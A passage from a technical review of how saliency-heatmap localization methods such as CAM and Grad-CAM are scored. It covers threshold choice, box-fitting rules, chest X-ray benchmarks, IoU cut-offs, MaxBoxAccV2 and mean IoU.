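Researchers seem to have adopted some of these thresholds mostly out of habit. *Semantic-Aware Graph Matching Mechanism for Multi-Label Image Recognition* (2023) used CAM's 20% and described it only as "empirically set". *Region-CAM* (2025) used 35%. Sun and colleagues did show the effect of moving away from their chosen threshold. At 30% the box took in too much background, and above 45% it covered only part of the target. They judged this from example images and didn't report a score for each threshold.

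Du and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5, using 1,000 training images. On the ImageNet validation images, their lowest error was 38.2%, at α = 1.5. (One of their tables gives 1.1, which is probably a mistake because it isn't a multiple of 0.5.) The best α depended on which layer of the network supplied the heatmap. It was 0.5 for the earliest layer they tried, 1.5 for the layer they settled on and 1.0 for the two others.

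Dabkowski and Gal used a threshold of 0.5, which is higher than CAM's 20%. They trained a second network to draw a sharp mask around whatever the classifier needs, so most heatmap values are presumably close to 0 or 1 and the exact threshold matters less. Their error on ImageNet was 36.9%. For most of the other methods, they quoted errors from Fong and Vedaldi at tuned thresholds, and the lowest of those errors was 38.7%. If the thresholds made this comparison unfair, they probably favored the other methods.

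### Three rules on the same photographs

Fong and Vedaldi tested several methods on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images, counting a box as a hit at an IoU of 0.5. They used a held-out set to find the best setting for each pair of method and rule. The table gives each error in percent, followed by the best setting in brackets. The first rule applies a fixed value to heatmaps rescaled to the range 0 to 1, so the value is a fraction of the maximum.

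| Method | Error by value (best τ) | Error by energy (best share) | Error by mean (best α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 44.0 (0.10) | 43.1 (95%) | 43.2 (0.5) |
| Gradient | 46.0 (0.25) | 43.9 (10%) | 41.7 (5.0) |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 (0.15) | 38.7 (60%) | 39.0 (1.5) |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 (0.30) | 48.0 (70%) | 47.5 (1.0) |
| Guided backprop | 50.2 (0.05) | 47.0 (30%) | 42.0 (4.5) |
| Occlusion | 51.2 (0.30) | 49.4 (55%) | 48.6 (1.0) |

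The gradient method scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would affect the class score, and guided backprop is a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass. Excitation backprop passes the class score back through the network along its positive connections. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score drops. Fong and Vedaldi's own method, the learned mask, searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, stops the classifier from detecting the class.

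Their method ranks first under the value rule, second under the energy rule and fourth under the mean rule. Excitation backprop ranks third under the value rule and first under the other two. The ranks change even though every method uses its best setting under each rule. With 50,000 images, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.2 points, so chance can't explain these changes.

Fong and Vedaldi calculated the errors in the mean column for gradient, guided backprop and excitation backprop with code from the excitation backprop paper. Some of the drop in those three rows, such as guided backprop's 8.2 points, might therefore come from other differences in the procedure. The change at the top between the value and energy columns doesn't depend on that code.

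Thresholding by value, the most common convention, gave the highest error for all six methods. For comparison, Dabkowski and Gal's baselines give an error of 59.7% for a box around the entire image and 46.3% for a centred box that covers half of it. With value thresholding, Grad-CAM, guided backprop and occlusion all do worse than the centred box, and gradient and excitation backprop beat it by no more than 0.3 points. With mean thresholding, excitation backprop beats it by more than 7 points. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether a method appears to locate objects better than a fixed box.

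The best settings also vary widely, with α ranging from 0.5 for the learned mask to 5.0 for the gradient, probably because the heatmaps differ in texture. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, with weak responses scattered over the image, so only values far above the mean are informative. The learned mask is smooth and can keep 95% of its energy without including much background. A single setting for all the methods would have put some of them at a disadvantage.

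Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, ran a similar test on the first 2,000 ImageNet validation images, with a percentile rule in place of the energy rule. They compared ten existing methods with three versions of their own. Switching from the value rule to the mean rule reversed the order of two existing methods. The error rose from 44% to 48% for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, and fell from 48% to 44% for excitation backprop.

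The percentile rule gives every object the same area and, as one would expect, did poorly. It produced the highest error of the three rules for nine of the ten existing methods. It also narrowed the range of their errors to 49–52%, compared with 44–55% under the value rule. One version of Elliott and colleagues' own method still had the lowest error, alone or tied, under all three rules.

Switching from value to mean thresholding lowered guided backprop's error by 8.2 points in Fong and Vedaldi's results but raised it by one point in Elliott and colleagues'. The two sets of results came from different networks and probably from different ways of drawing the box. Elliott and colleagues drew it around the largest connected region, while in the excitation backprop paper it enclosed every pixel that passed the threshold. The choice can make a large difference for a speckled heatmap.

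### A separate threshold for each image

All the settings above stay the same for every image in a test set, even when the resulting τ varies. Sun and colleagues compared three thresholds on several radar images and found that the best one differed from image to image. They suggested adjusting the threshold dynamically in future work but didn't test this.

The simplest way to find the best threshold for an image is to try many and compare each resulting mask with the human-drawn one. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) did this for brain tumours, trying percentiles from 70 to 97 on each scan. The best percentile ranged from 71 to 96 depending on tumour size, which means keeping 29% of the pixels in one scan and 4% in another. Any fixed percentile would therefore have been badly wrong for some scans.

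This kind of search uses the ground truth to choose the threshold, so it can't be used to estimate how well a method would do on a new scan. It does set an upper limit, because no other way of picking a percentile in that range could have scored higher on the same heatmaps. The limit was low, with a mean IoU of 0.26 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.16 for both Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM, another CAM variant. Most of the error must therefore come from the heatmaps and not from the choice of percentile.

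The same issue can arise before thresholding, when the heatmap method has a setting of its own. Winsor-CAM adds up Grad-CAM heatmaps from all layers of a network and has a percentile setting that limits how much the strongest layers can contribute. Wall and colleagues thresholded every method's heatmaps with Otsu's method, but chose Winsor-CAM's percentile separately for each image to give the highest IoU with the human mask. Its main reported IoU on PASCAL VOC was 46.8%, compared with 39.0% for Grad-CAM, which has no such setting. With one percentile for all images, Winsor-CAM's best IoU was 44.5%, still well above Grad-CAM's, so part of the 7.8-point lead comes from using the human masks to choose each image's percentile.

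A less extreme option is to search for one threshold per group of images. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) warned that a poor threshold can give a low IoU that doesn't reflect how well a heatmap overlaps the object, so it used the best of 49 thresholds for each combination of method, object class and network. Grad-CAM scored higher than HiResCAM, the method the paper recommends. The paper suggests that this is because Grad-CAM tends to spread beyond the regions the network used. If so, even a carefully chosen threshold can give a higher score to a heatmap that describes the classifier less accurately.

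Zhai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation*, chose a threshold for each image without using human-drawn masks. Their method, BAS, trains a network to produce a map of the object directly. Two of the quantities it minimizes during training can also be used to score a finished mask. The first is how strongly the area outside the mask still activates the class, compared with the whole image, and the second is the size of the mask. A good mask is small but leaves little evidence of the object outside it. For each image, they made masks at a series of thresholds and kept the mask with the lowest sum of the two quantities.

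They tried this on BAS, CAM and three other methods that improve on CAM, using the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images. The scores are mIoU in percent, which is the IoU between masks, averaged over classes.

| Threshold | CAM | CDA | ReCAM | AdvCAM | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 48.8 | 50.8 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 57.7 |
| One per image | 49.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 57.8 |

CAM gained 0.7 points and BAS only 0.1, which narrowed the gap between them from 8.9 points to 8.3. The order of the methods stayed the same. Zhai and colleagues think BAS gained so little because its maps contain few uncertain areas, so moving the threshold doesn't change the mask much.

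These gains are surprisingly small, given that the paper says the best threshold varies significantly between images and calls a single threshold for the whole dataset inappropriate. A single threshold may lower scores less than the example images suggest, or the thresholds chosen using the two quantities may often be wrong. The paper doesn't report the score with the best possible threshold for each image, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

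## Fitting a box to the thresholded region

When thresholding a heatmap leaves several patches, the evaluator has to choose a rule for which patches the box should enclose. If there is only one patch, every rule gives the same box.

### Four rules

| Rule | What the evaluator draws | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | One box around everything that passes | That box |
| Largest region | One box around the largest connected region | That box |
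| Best match | A box around each connected region | Only the box that overlaps a human box most |
| Every box | A box around each connected region | All boxes, with wrong ones reported as false positives |

The rule of drawing the box around only the largest region comes from the original CAM paper. Singh and Lee used it for HaS, and *Region-CAM* still described it as common practice in 2025. Dabkowski and Gal instead drew the tightest box around all the pixels that passed the threshold, which works if no stray background pixels pass too.

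Suppose the top-left pixel of heatmap A has a value of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.12. The pixels that pass are the object's 6×6 square and this stray pixel. A box around all of them measures 8×8 and has an IoU of 36/64, or 0.56. A box around only the largest region excludes the stray pixel and has an IoU of 1.0.

The largest-region rule fails in a different case. Suppose the mask covers a 4×4 object exactly but also includes a 5×5 patch of background, with a one-pixel gap between them. The largest-region rule puts the box around the background, for an IoU of 0, while the best-match rule puts it around the object, for an IoU of 1.0. A box around all the mask's pixels measures 10×5 and has an IoU of 16/50, or 0.32.

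Sometimes only a box around all the pixels above the threshold fits the object. For example, a heatmap may highlight a bird's head and tail but not its body. If only the two leftmost and two rightmost columns of a 6×6 object pass the threshold, a box around all the passing pixels matches the object exactly, but a box around either piece has an IoU of 12/36, or 0.33.

| Rule | Stray pixel | Background patch | Object in two pieces |
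|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 0.56 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Largest region | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Best match | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Every box, at δ = 0.5 | 1 hit, 1 false positive | 1 hit, 1 false positive | 2 false positives |

*Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation* (2024) uses a method that finds objects without labels but sometimes splits them, such as an animal into head and body, or a car into doors and the rest. The paper therefore adds a "superbox" around the largest connected region of all the foreground parts combined. It reports one score for the superbox alone and another for all the boxes, where a match by any box counts.

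### Why the best-match rule replaced the largest region

Choe and colleagues used the largest-region rule in MaxBoxAcc, the measure they proposed in 2020. They soon replaced it with the best-match rule in a revised version, MaxBoxAccV2, because the old rule assumes that the object of interest is usually large. For each image, the new rule takes the highest IoU between any predicted box and any human box:

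IoUₙ(τ) = maxᵢ,ⱼ IoU(boxₙᵢ(τ), Bₙⱼ)

Here boxₙᵢ(τ) is the box around the i-th region in image n, and Bₙⱼ is the j-th human box.

This is a fairer test of the heatmap. In the example with the background patch, the heatmap highlights the object, but the largest-region rule gives it the same score as a heatmap that doesn't highlight the object at all. That rule is also very sensitive to the size of the background patch. Shrinking the patch from 5×5 to 3×3 would raise the IoU from 0 to 1.0 without changing the heatmap's values on the object.

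The drawback of the best-match rule is that it uses the human annotation to pick the box. A deployed system has no annotation, so it would have to choose another way, such as by size or peak value, and might choose the background. The rule measures whether one of the regions fits the object, which is easier than identifying that region.

The best-match rule also doesn't penalize extra boxes, so a mask with one correct region and twenty wrong ones scores the same as a mask with only the correct region. For the same heatmap, τ and δ, the best-match rule never gives a lower score than the largest-region rule, because the largest region's box is always among the candidates. Switching to the best-match rule can raise scores the most for heatmaps that break into many pieces.

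The published results don't show how much the new rule alone affected the rankings, because MaxBoxAccV2 also averages over three overlap cut-offs, and Choe and colleagues switched from each network's best training checkpoint to its last one at the same time. On the CUB bird photographs, ADL's average lead over CAM fell from 2.0 points under MaxBoxAcc to zero under MaxBoxAccV2, and HaS went from 1.9 points ahead of CAM to 0.5 behind. Choe and colleagues' overall conclusion was still that the later methods hadn't clearly improved on CAM.

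*CAM Back Again* (2024) points out that how the final predicted region is obtained depends on which of the two measures the evaluator uses. The same method can therefore end up with different predicted boxes for the same photograph.

### Objects that don't suit a box

A box can describe an object poorly even when the thresholded region is right. For example, if an object covers only the ten pixels on the diagonal of a 10×10 image, its human-drawn box is the whole image, 90% of which is background. A heatmap that marks exactly those ten pixels gets a box IoU of 1.0, but so does one that marks every pixel.

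Fitting a box can also exaggerate some errors. If the heatmap covers only half the length of a thin diagonal object whose true box is 10×10, the fitted box is 5×5 and the IoU is 25/100, or 0.25. If the same object were horizontal, with a 10×1 box, the IoU would be 5/10, or 0.5. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, only the horizontal case counts as a hit.

The diagonal object also shows that the evaluator has to define "connected". The object splits into ten one-pixel regions if connected pixels must share an edge, but it is a single region if touching corners are enough.

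Small errors in the heatmap lower IoU more for thin objects. If the heatmap extends one pixel too far above and below an object 10 pixels wide and 1 pixel high, the IoU falls to 10/30, or 0.33. One extra pixel on all four sides of a 6×6 object still gives 0.56. This is especially a problem for CAM, because it stretches a coarse grid to the size of the image.

*TricubeNet* (2021) handles tilted objects by fitting the smallest rotated rectangle around each region. This gives a tighter outline, but it only helps if the human-drawn boxes are rotated too, and those in ImageNet and CUB are upright. TricubeNet also raises the threshold to separate objects that partly overlap, then enlarges each rectangle to make up for the lost pixels. The enlargement works because the network outputs a bump of a known shape for each object. A classifier's heatmap has no known shape, so there is no obvious factor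 for enlarging the box.

Neighbouring objects of the same class tend to merge. Two 4×4 objects that touch side by side form a single 4×8 region, even if the heatmap covers both perfectly. The box around that region has an IoU of 16/32, or 0.5, with either human box, which is just enough for a hit. With three such objects in a row, the IoU falls to 0.33.

According to *Dual-Thresholded Heatmap-Guided Proposal Clustering and Negative Certainty Supervision with Enhanced Base Network* (2025), no single threshold both separates neighbouring objects and covers each one fully. Heatmap values are highest at the centre of each object and fade towards its edges, so a high threshold cuts objects short and a low one merges neighbours. The paper therefore uses boxes from both thresholds only to guide the choice among candidate boxes from another source.

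### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are a hard case because the findings vary widely in size and number. A nodule may fill only 0.5% of the image, an enlarged heart fills about 17%, and fluid can collect around both lungs at once. The most widely used benchmark, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 findings. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. A radiologist also drew 984 boxes on 880 of the images, covering eight of the findings.

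In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) introduced the first version of this dataset and a rule for fitting boxes to heatmaps. They rescaled each heatmap to 0 to 255 and thresholded it separately at 60 and 180 (about 0.24 and 0.71 on a 0-to-1 scale). They drew a box around every isolated region in both masks, which gave about one to three boxes per heatmap.

Using two thresholds often produces a large box and a small one around the same peak. This gives two chances to match the size of the finding, but one of the boxes will often be wrong. Wang and colleagues reported the average number of false positives alongside the accuracy, so readers could see this drawback. For pneumonia at δ = 0.5, their method found 3.3% of the annotated boxes, with an average of 1.13 false positives. They called their thresholding "ad-hoc" and expected a more sophisticated method to do better, but they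 only wanted a rough location to help with tasks such as automatic report writing.

The box rule also affects scores for human outlines. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) compared three radiologists' outlines with those of two others, on a different set of X-rays. As a control, Qiu moved each of the three radiologists' boxes elsewhere without changing its size. With a separate box for each connected region, the radiologists clearly beat the control on 7 of 8 findings at an IoU cut-off of 0.1. With one box around the entire outline, they did so on 5 of 7, as the eighth finding dropped out because the control already did too well on it. When Qiu swapped the two groups' roles, the count was four findings under either rule.

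Both rules work poorly when there are findings on both sides of the chest. Qiu scored only the largest region in each prediction, and a single box can't match two separate annotations. A box around the findings on both sides covers everything between them, including the heart.

Qiu also found that the choice of box rule can change a result by more than most improvements papers report for new methods. The size of the effect depends on how fragmented the mask is. The advantage of Qiu's own method, PACE, over two CAM-type heatmaps also depended on the box rule.

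### OneBox

In *CLARiTy*, Statheros, Wang and Klein (2025) replaced the two fixed thresholds with a procedure called OneBox, which they tuned separately for each finding. Their heatmaps come from a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns how much weight, or attention, to give each. CLARiTy multiplies the attention map for each finding by a predicted mask of the region where that finding could occur, such as the lungs or the heart.

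OneBox then turns the heatmap into boxes in four steps:

1. It blurs the heatmap by a width σ, which can be zero.
2. It applies a low threshold, t_lo, to get "support" regions and a high threshold, t_hi, to get "core" regions.
3. It keeps a support region only if it contains a core of at least four pixels.
4. For each region it keeps, it draws a box partway between the core's box and the support's box, as set by a fraction s. It then scales this box about its centre by a factor α.

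When t_lo is 0.12 and t_hi is 0.4, both the object and the stray pixel in heatmap A pass the low threshold. OneBox keeps the object because it has a core of 16 pixels, and drops the stray pixel because it has no core.

The interpolation helps when neither threshold gives the right box. Without the stray pixel, a t_lo of 0.10 gives an 8×8 support region, which is too large, while the 4×4 core is too small. Interpolating halfway between them (s = 0.5) gives a 6×6 box that fits the object exactly.

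OneBox doesn't solve the problem of the background patch. Despite its name, it draws one box per region rather than one per image, so it also draws a box around the patch if the patch is bright enough to have a core.

For each finding, Statheros and colleagues tried all 15,390 combinations of five blur widths σ, 171 pairs of thresholds t_lo and t_hi, six values of s and three of α. They ran this search on 442 X-rays with human-drawn boxes and kept the other 438 for testing. They chose the combination with the highest accuracy, averaged over five overlap cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9, and broke ties by the number of boxes.

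These are the settings they chose for images of 224×224 pixels, with the findings in order of size:

| Finding | Median box, % of image | σ (pixels) | t_lo | t_hi | s | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Mass | 1.6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 2.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 3.1 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
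| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 5.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| Pneumonia | 6.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Infiltration (hazy lung tissue) | 6.4 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.4 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

For five of the eight findings, the two thresholds are only 0.05 apart, the smallest gap in the search. OneBox then works much like a single threshold tuned for each finding, which suggests that the tuning matters more here than the two-threshold design. But in the model version for 512×512 images, only nodules have a gap this small.

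Many combinations of settings seem to work about equally well, so the individual values don't mean much. When Statheros and colleagues repeated the search on 500 random resamples of the tuning images, they usually got different settings, but average accuracy on the test images changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

CLARiTy finds every annotated case of cardiomegaly at cut-offs up to 0.5, while the other seven findings average about 20% at 0.5. The predicted mask confines the heatmap roughly to the heart, and a t_lo of 0.05 probably keeps nearly all of that region, so the box may depend more on anatomy than on evidence of disease. Qiu found that a fixed box located every cardiomegaly case under a loose overlap criterion.

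### How much comes from the box rule

Statheros and colleagues also applied the 2017 rule to the same CLARiTy heatmaps. The table gives the percentage of annotated boxes found at three overlap cut-offs, averaged over the eight findings, for the 224-pixel model. In the rows with a limit, they kept only the boxes with the highest peaks.

| Box rule | Boxes per annotated finding | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 |
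|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 rule, no limit | 3.89 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 30.2 |
| OneBox, no limit | 1.60 | 78.0 | 52.9 | 30.3 |
| 2017 rule, at most two | 2.00 | 67.2 | 46.7 | 25.5 |
| OneBox, at most two | 1.52 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 29.8 |
| 2017 rule, one | 1.00 | 50.7 | 25.2 | 14.4 |
| OneBox, one | 1.00 | 64.0 | 43.9 | 26.1 |

Without a limit on the number of boxes, the 2017 rule does better than OneBox at the looser cut-offs and about equally well at 0.5, but it draws more than twice as many boxes. When only one box is allowed, OneBox locates nearly twice as many findings as the 2017 rule at 0.5. The 2017 rule would therefore score about the same as OneBox or higher on a measure that ignores extra boxes, but OneBox is clearly better for a user who wants one box per finding.

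The limit may be somewhat unfair to the 2017 rule. Its large and small boxes around the same peak have the same peak value, so ranking by peak can't put the better-fitting box first. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of OneBox's design from those of its tuning, because the 2017 thresholds are fixed while OneBox was tuned on human boxes. A single threshold tuned for each finding would have been a useful third option.

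The box rule also affects how CLARiTy compares with other methods. ThoraX-PriorNet, an earlier method, has a published score of 20.1% at the same image size and a cut-off of 0.5. With one box per finding, CLARiTy's heatmaps score lower than that under the 2017 rule (14.4%) and higher under OneBox (26.1%). With no limit on the number of boxes, they score higher under both rules. A fair comparison would need to account for how many boxes ThoraX-PriorNet drew.

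To test how the heatmap affects the score, Statheros and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the model and scored each version with OneBox on the tuning images. Removing the predicted mask lowered the average score over the five cut-offs from 0.391 to 0.339, a fall of 13%. Keeping the mask but no longer training it to match the anatomy caused the largest fall, 23%. Changing the pretrained weights, the pooling or the classification loss lowered the score by 2–7%.

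Averaging the test results in the same way over cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5 gives a rough comparison. With one box per finding, replacing OneBox with the 2017 rule lowers the average by 34%, more than any of the changes to the model. The same replacement lowers the average by 12% with at most two boxes and raises it by 7% with no limit. These figures use different images and cut-offs from the model tests, and each model test relied on a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. But the number of boxes the evaluator allows clearly affects whether the box rule matters more than the heatmap.

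Using a single enclosing box sharply lowered the score on a second dataset, RSNA Pneumonia, which has new annotations for some of the same X-rays. Its positive test images have an average of 1.6 boxes each. With OneBox tuned on this dataset, the 224-pixel model had a hit at an IoU of 0.3 in 83% of the positive images. When Statheros and colleagues rescored it with one enclosing box per image, to match an earlier paper's convention, the figure fell to 44%. Pneumonia often affects both lungs, so many of the enclosing boxes presumably covered a lot of healthy chest. Using several boxes also gives the model more chances to match an annotation.

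They also tested CLARiTy on VinDr-CXR, a dataset of X-rays from hospitals in another country, and retuned only OneBox. At a cut-off of 0.5, this raised average accuracy over six findings from 18.9% to 25.1% for the 224-pixel model and from 24.8% to 28.5% for the 512-pixel model. Most of the improvement came from cardiomegaly, where accuracy rose from 57% to 86% in the smaller model and from 59% to 93% in the larger one. The average for the other five findings rose only from 11.2% to 12.9% in the smaller model and fell from 18.1% to 15.7% in the larger one. Retuning seems mainly to have corrected the size of the box around the heart.

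## How much overlap counts as a hit

The overlap cut-off, δ, turns each box's IoU into a hit or a miss, which discards most of the information in the IoU. At the usual δ of 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.95, and a box with 0.49 counts the same as one that doesn't touch the object.

In the running example, a threshold τ of 0.15 gives heatmap A a box with a perfect IoU of 1.0. Heatmap B's IoU never exceeds 0.56 at any threshold. With each at its best threshold, both heatmaps are hits at δ = 0.5, but only A is a hit at δ = 0.7.

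With τ fixed at 0.2 instead, A's IoU is 0.44 and B's is 0.56. Both count as hits at δ = 0.3, only B does at 0.5, and neither does at 0.7.

According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, the 0.5 cut-off became standard in object detection through PASCAL VOC. Choe and colleagues kept it for MaxBoxAcc because earlier WSOL papers had used it.

### How large an error each cut-off allows

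The table shows the largest errors a box can have and still count as a hit. The second and third columns are for a box with the right centre and proportions but the wrong size. The last column is for a box of the right size that is shifted to one side.

| δ | Sides too long by | Sides too short by | Shift, as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% | 45% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 33% |
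| 0.7 | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A box with ρ times the area of the human box can't have an IoU above 1/ρ, however well centred it is. Qiu measured this ratio on chest X-rays and found a median of 5.92 for CAM, 2.80 for Grad-CAM and 1.40 for PACE. At least half of CAM's boxes therefore couldn't exceed an IoU of 0.17, so CAM couldn't have located more than half of the findings at δ = 0.25. The same limit applies to Grad-CAM at δ = 0.5 and to PACE only at δ = 0.75. Comparing methods at a single δ therefore partly compares their box sizes, which also depend on τ and the box rule.

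Strict cut-offs also require more precision than a coarse heatmap has. If CAM's grid is 14×14 and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 pixels. For a square object half as wide as the image, a centred box can extend 23 pixels too far on each side and still count as a hit at δ = 0.5, but only 3 pixels at δ = 0.9.

*Pro2SAM* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) got around this with the Segment Anything Model, an existing model trained on over a billion masks. *Pro2SAM* uses a coarse heatmap to choose among the sharp masks that this model proposes. At δ = 0.9, it scored a hit on 48.4% of CUB images and 46.0% of ImageNet images. This is useful for locating objects, but the precise edges come from the segmentation model, so a high score at δ = 0.9 is weak evidence of which parts of the image a classifier used.

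Small objects are another problem for strict cut-offs. A two-pixel sideways shift lowers the IoU to 0.90 for an object 40 pixels wide, but to 0.33 for one 4 pixels wide. For tiny targets in satellite and aerial images, *UHR-Micro* (2026) replaces the hit with a continuous score:

S = IoU + 0.5 (1 − IoU) · C · Λ

C is higher when the centres of the two boxes are closer, and Λ is higher when their areas are more alike. Both have a maximum of 1. A box with an IoU of 0.33, the right size and a C of 0.5 scores 0.5. The measure still has a cut-off, because it ignores any pair of boxes that scores below 0.3.

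### Hit rates at three cut-offs

Kim and colleagues listed the hit rates at each δ for HaS and CutMix on CUB, with negative weights clamped. The figures are percentages.

| Normalization | HaS, δ = 0.3 | HaS, δ = 0.5 | HaS, δ = 0.7 | CutMix, δ = 0.3 | CutMix, δ = 0.5 | CutMix, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVR | 98.41 | 86.56 | 46.82 | 98.74 | 89.25 | 49.59 |
| Min-max | 97.62 | 84.43 | 43.89 | 98.50 | 88.13 | 48.03 |
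| Max | 97.45 | 83.88 | 43.36 | 98.39 | 87.94 | 47.53 |
| PaS | 94.74 | 75.47 | 39.75 | 97.39 | 82.91 | 42.87 |

CutMix with IVR looks nearly perfect at δ = 0.3, but no shared threshold gives it more than 49.59% at δ = 0.7. At the threshold that gives 89.25% at δ = 0.5, at least 39.6% of the boxes must therefore have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7. These boxes are roughly in the right place but often noticeably too large or too small.

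Within each method, the four normalizations rank in the same order at all three cut-offs, but the gaps between them change. IVR's lead over PaS for CutMix is 1.4 points at δ = 0.3, 6.3 at 0.5 and 6.7 at 0.7. Someone who looked only at δ = 0.3 might conclude that normalization hardly matters for CutMix. Across methods, one pair changes order. HaS with IVR is 0.02 points ahead of CutMix with max normalization at δ = 0.3, but 1.4 points behind at 0.5.

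### The average over cut-offs

MaxBoxAccV2 averages the hit rates at these three cut-offs because users differ in how precise a box they need. The formula in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* amounts to:

MaxBoxAccV2 = ⅓ Σ_δ max_τ BoxAcc(τ, δ), for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7

This restores some of the lost information. In the running example, heatmap A scores 100% and heatmap B scores 67%, because B's best box is a hit at two of the three cut-offs.

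The catch is that the formula picks the best τ separately for each δ. Different thresholds give different boxes, so there may be no single set of boxes that earns the averaged score. Suppose a test set has two images and the evaluator can choose between two thresholds:

| Threshold | IoU, image 1 | IoU, image 2 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
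| High | 0.40 | 0.40 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Best for each δ | varies | varies | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

The reported score would be 67%, but a user who has to settle on one threshold can't get more than 50%.

Kim and colleagues found that the best τ for δ = 0.7 was usually lower than for the other two cut-offs, which made the boxes larger. This is probably because a box has to cover nearly the whole object to reach 0.7, while a box around just the brightest part of the heatmap can be enough for 0.3.

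An evaluator could avoid the problem by choosing the single τ that gives the highest average over the three cut-offs. Scores could only stay the same or fall, and they would fall most for methods whose best thresholds are far apart, so the ranking might change.

Models that predict boxes directly don't have this problem. *Jag* (2026), which describes a model that finds the object a phrase refers to, scores one fixed set of boxes at ten cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results. Jag beat its base model by about 10 to 14 points on this average across three datasets. But on one of them, RefCOCO, the base model scored higher at δ = 0.95 (22.4% versus 20.9%). An average can hide a reversal like this, so it helps to publish the hit rate at each cut-off too.

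### Hit rate against mean IoU

The simplest way to avoid choosing δ is to average the IoUs themselves. This is equivalent to averaging the hit rate over every possible cut-off from 0 to 1, using the same boxes throughout:

mean IoU = ∫₀¹ (hit rate at δ) dδ

Murtaza and colleagues compared the two measures for eight methods, using human-drawn boxes to choose the models and thresholds. Besides four familiar methods, they tested NL-CCAM, which combines the heatmaps of several classes, and three methods based on vision transformers (TS-CAM, SCM and SAT). Hit rates use δ = 0.5, and all figures are percentages.

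| Method | ImageNet: hit rate | ImageNet: mean IoU | CUB: hit rate | CUB: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 64.06 | 57.89 | 70.40 | 56.71 |
| HaS | 63.77 | 58.49 | 75.85 | 59.81 |
| ACoL | 62.93 | 56.39 | 74.64 | 58.29 |
| ADL | 65.11 | 58.46 | 76.63 | 60.12 |
| NL-CCAM | 60.63 | 54.98 | 65.58 | 54.76 |
| TS-CAM | 66.75 | 59.54 | 90.19 | 69.78 |
| SCM | 61.76 | 54.55 | 91.56 | 70.27 |
| SAT | 70.12 | 62.80 | 92.14 | 73.67 |

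On ImageNet, CAM has a higher hit rate than HaS but a lower mean IoU. Switching to mean IoU also moves HaS ahead of ADL, by 0.03 points, and reverses the order of SCM and NL-CCAM. SAT ranks first and TS-CAM second on both metrics.

These swaps are all between methods with similar scores. CAM leads HaS by 0.29 points in hit rate, but the sampling error on each hit rate is about 0.5 points with the 10,000 test images the paper cites. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the models in four other ways, HaS beat CAM on mean IoU in three cases and on hit rate in two. When they chose models by classification accuracy, the swap between SCM and NL-CCAM reversed, with NL-CCAM ahead on hit rate and SCM ahead on mean IoU. It seems safest to treat such pairs as tied.

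On CUB, the two measures rank the methods in the same order in this table. However, the paper's supplement lists ADL's mean IoU as 59.12 instead of 60.12, which would put it below HaS. The supplement's figure is probably right, because the supplement repeats it for a second way of choosing the model, which gave the same hit rate. If so, there is one swap on CUB as well.

When nearly every box counts as a hit, the hit rate can no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. On CUB, SAT leads SCM by 3.4 points on mean IoU but by only 0.6 on hit rate. Murtaza and colleagues point out that SAT's hit rate of 92% makes CUB look almost solved, while its mean IoU is only about 73%. That gap alone doesn't show much, because a method whose boxes all had an IoU of 0.73 would have a hit rate of 100%.

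A mean IoU of 0.55 could come from boxes that are all mediocre, or from a mixture of perfect boxes and useless ones. Raising one box's IoU from 0.05 to 0.15 also increases the mean as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.55, although the first improvement is unlikely to help anyone.

A hit rate is easier to interpret if the cut-off reflects what a user needs. *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about chest X-rays, calls an IoU of 0.3 "acceptable" and 0.5 "good". It also reports two mean IoUs, one of which covers only boxes that reached 0.3, so it can't fall below 0.3 however many findings the model misses. A mean IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which boxes it includes.

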